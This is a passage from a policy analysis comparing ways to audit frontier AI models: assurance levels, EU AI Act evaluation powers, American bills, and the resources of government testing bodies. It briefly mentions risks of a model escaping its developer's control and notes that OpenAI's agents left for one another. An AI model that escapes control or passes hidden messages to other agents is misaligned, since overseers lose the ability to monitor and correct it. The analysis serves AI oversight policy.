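AAL-1 reflects the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also examines the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and how it makes decisions about safety.

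At AAL-3, auditors would make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so the proposal calls for research and trial audits to make them possible.

The levels describe confidence in the auditor's findings, so a high level doesn't mean a model is safe. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a model is dangerous. It could also rule out deception by a company whose risk estimate later turned out to be far too low because of an honest mistake.

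Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and they want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, as one already does for the accountants who audit American public companies. Brundage and colleagues consider who should pay an open problem and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits. Their caution about payment is more convincing because it goes against that interest.

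### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has the strongest powers to check developers from outside. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require documents and information from a developer, and it can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can therefore examine the risk even if the developer seems to have followed its own framework.

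Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require extra safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand a model's source code and weights (its trained parameters), along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the evaluators are trying. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

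The Commission selects the outside experts and must consider their ties to developers, including any contract with any AI company in at least the previous 12 months. This is close to the Gujarat reform, because the developer can object to an expert but can't choose one. If the Commission applies this test strictly, it could have trouble finding experts, because much of the experience in this field comes from working with developers.

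The Commission's own checks are still at an early stage. By May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview but had not gained access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its models. Britain's institute was the only government body that had tested Mythos Preview directly. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

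The powers work best when the Office knows what to ask for. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* lists a whistleblower channel among the new tools. The channel could help because an employee may know about a test that the developer never mentioned.

### Evaluators that developers engage

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories also engage outside evaluators for their own risk assessments. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. These requirements are separate from those for experts the Commission appoints.

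Scoring would make it harder for a developer to hire an obviously unqualified or dependent firm, but the developer could still choose the most lenient of several firms with good scores. The auditors in Gujarat were certified too, and rules limited how long they could work for one client. Scores would come closer to the repeat checks that helped there if they also reflected how well an evaluator's past results matched repeat tests by someone else.

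American states have also begun to legislate. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires audits from 2028. California has enacted Senate Bill 813, on independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405, on AI auditors. The Gujarat results suggest checking whether, under any such law, the developer still picks its auditor and whether anyone repeats some of the auditor's work.

Evaluators could also work inside the laboratories. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator on the premises could see problems as they arise, such as the notes OpenAI's agents left for one another in May. But the promises are voluntary, and their value depends on who picks the evaluators, who pays them and whether they can tell a regulator what they find.

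Working closely with a company may also affect an evaluator's judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became much more truthful once the incentives changed.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Access | After a bad finding |
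|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Three visits a year | The regulator can fine or close the factory |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The same visits, with repeat checks | The same penalties |
| Commission evaluation | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Up to everything the developer's employees have | Required safeguards, restriction or recall |
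| Outside evaluators under the EU's Code | The developer | The developer, if it hires a private firm | Whatever the developer arranges | The developer decides first, and the AI Office can step in |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to | The institute can't compel a response |

### The American federal proposals

The United States had no federal law requiring outside checks on frontier models at the start of December 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk.

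The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. It grew out of a longer draft that would have required developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

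Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The earlier version would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, perhaps before the first Illinois audit. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

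The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would make government review mandatory. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and again after a substantial change. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete its review and could get another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

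Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would let a court halt a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. CNA, which carried a Reuters summary of Politico's report, says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it about any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department, and no other agency, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

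| Proposal | Who checks the model | What could stop a release | Threshold for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The government, if the developer agrees | Nothing in the order | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Nothing in the draft it grew out of | None in that draft |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA's judgement, with no set level of harm |
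| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A judge's order, at the Commerce Department's request | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

Of the four, only Anthropic's draft prescribes a level of harm for halting a model, and none sets a pass mark on a named test. The draft's figures resemble those in California's SB 53, which define the catastrophes a developer must plan for. Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would use the figures to decide whether a model had to be switched off.

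The draft specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths within a year, and another has a 90 per cent chance of contributing to 40. The expected tolls are 100 and 36. The second model would fall below the threshold even if the deaths were certain. The first would be above it only if a judge accepted that a 1 per cent chance is a "foreseeable, imminent" risk. Companies and the government would have to argue this in court, probably with experts who disagreed about the 1 per cent estimate.

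The rules on payment are also weaker than Gujarat's. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would prevent the most direct form of pressure, but a developer could still replace an evaluator for reporting too many problems unless the law prohibited that.

The draft's likely coverage is better designed. Anthropic based the bill on its published framework, which would apply to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover rich laboratories with little revenue. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

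Khan warns that if Congress replaces state laws with a federal one before methods exist for measuring loss of control or self-improvement, neither level of government will have working rules in the meantime. Congress can cancel state laws immediately, but those methods may take years to develop.

### Whether governments have the staff and authority

The main objection to government checks is that officials have too few skilled staff to carry them out and too little authority to act on the results. The United States and Britain each have a public body that tests frontier models, and their records support parts of this objection.

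The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It has about $15 million this year, including part of a temporary loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI alone spent about 600 times that amount on research computing in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

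OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that went unreported, since companies choose what to put in these reports, and in June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. CAISI's staff are, according to Transformer, among the strongest technical people in Washington, so differences in money and political support may explain more of the gap than any difference in skill.

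CAISI's standing has been fragile. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. A law giving CAISI permanent duties would make it harder for an administration to sideline, but lawmakers have had trouble funding the center. An early draft of the federal legislation would have authorised $100 million a year, but a House budget rule limited a later bill to $20 million.

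The Trump administration could still act, however. In 2026 it used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model a few days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence and that the decision came from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. The government had not published a threshold for blocking the model. Under a clear legal standard, Anthropic would have had a specific finding to challenge, and CAISI's results would have been evidence for or against that finding.

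Britain's institute has done respected work without the power to compel companies to cooperate. It tested Mythos Preview when the European Commission, though backed by legislation, could not. But the institute tests only what companies agree to show it, and they could agree to show less if its findings began to harm them. The Commission can now order access but is still building the capacity to use it.

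Understaffing would matter more under a law with a review deadline. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year under the American AI Security Act, and each model takes one NSA team the full 60 days. Each team could review about six models a year, so with two teams, eight models could be released unreviewed. Four teams would be enough if the models arrived at regular intervals, which they probably wouldn't. Khan makes the same criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers proceed if CAISI ran late. Making every model wait for its review would prevent unreviewed releases, but it would also let an understaffed agency delay harmless models indefinitely.

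Gottheimer argues that private evaluators can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Khan thinks a government service could be more independent than a new industry of assessors and quicker to set up, since it would have to cover only about five leading laboratories.

Governments also have information that would help answer the hardest question, which is whether a risk estimate is right. A developer can measure how much its model helps with a cyberattack, but it has to guess how many groups are planning one and what they already know how to do. Intelligence agencies may have evidence about both. Khan notes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use this evidence in model evaluations don't yet exist in usable form.
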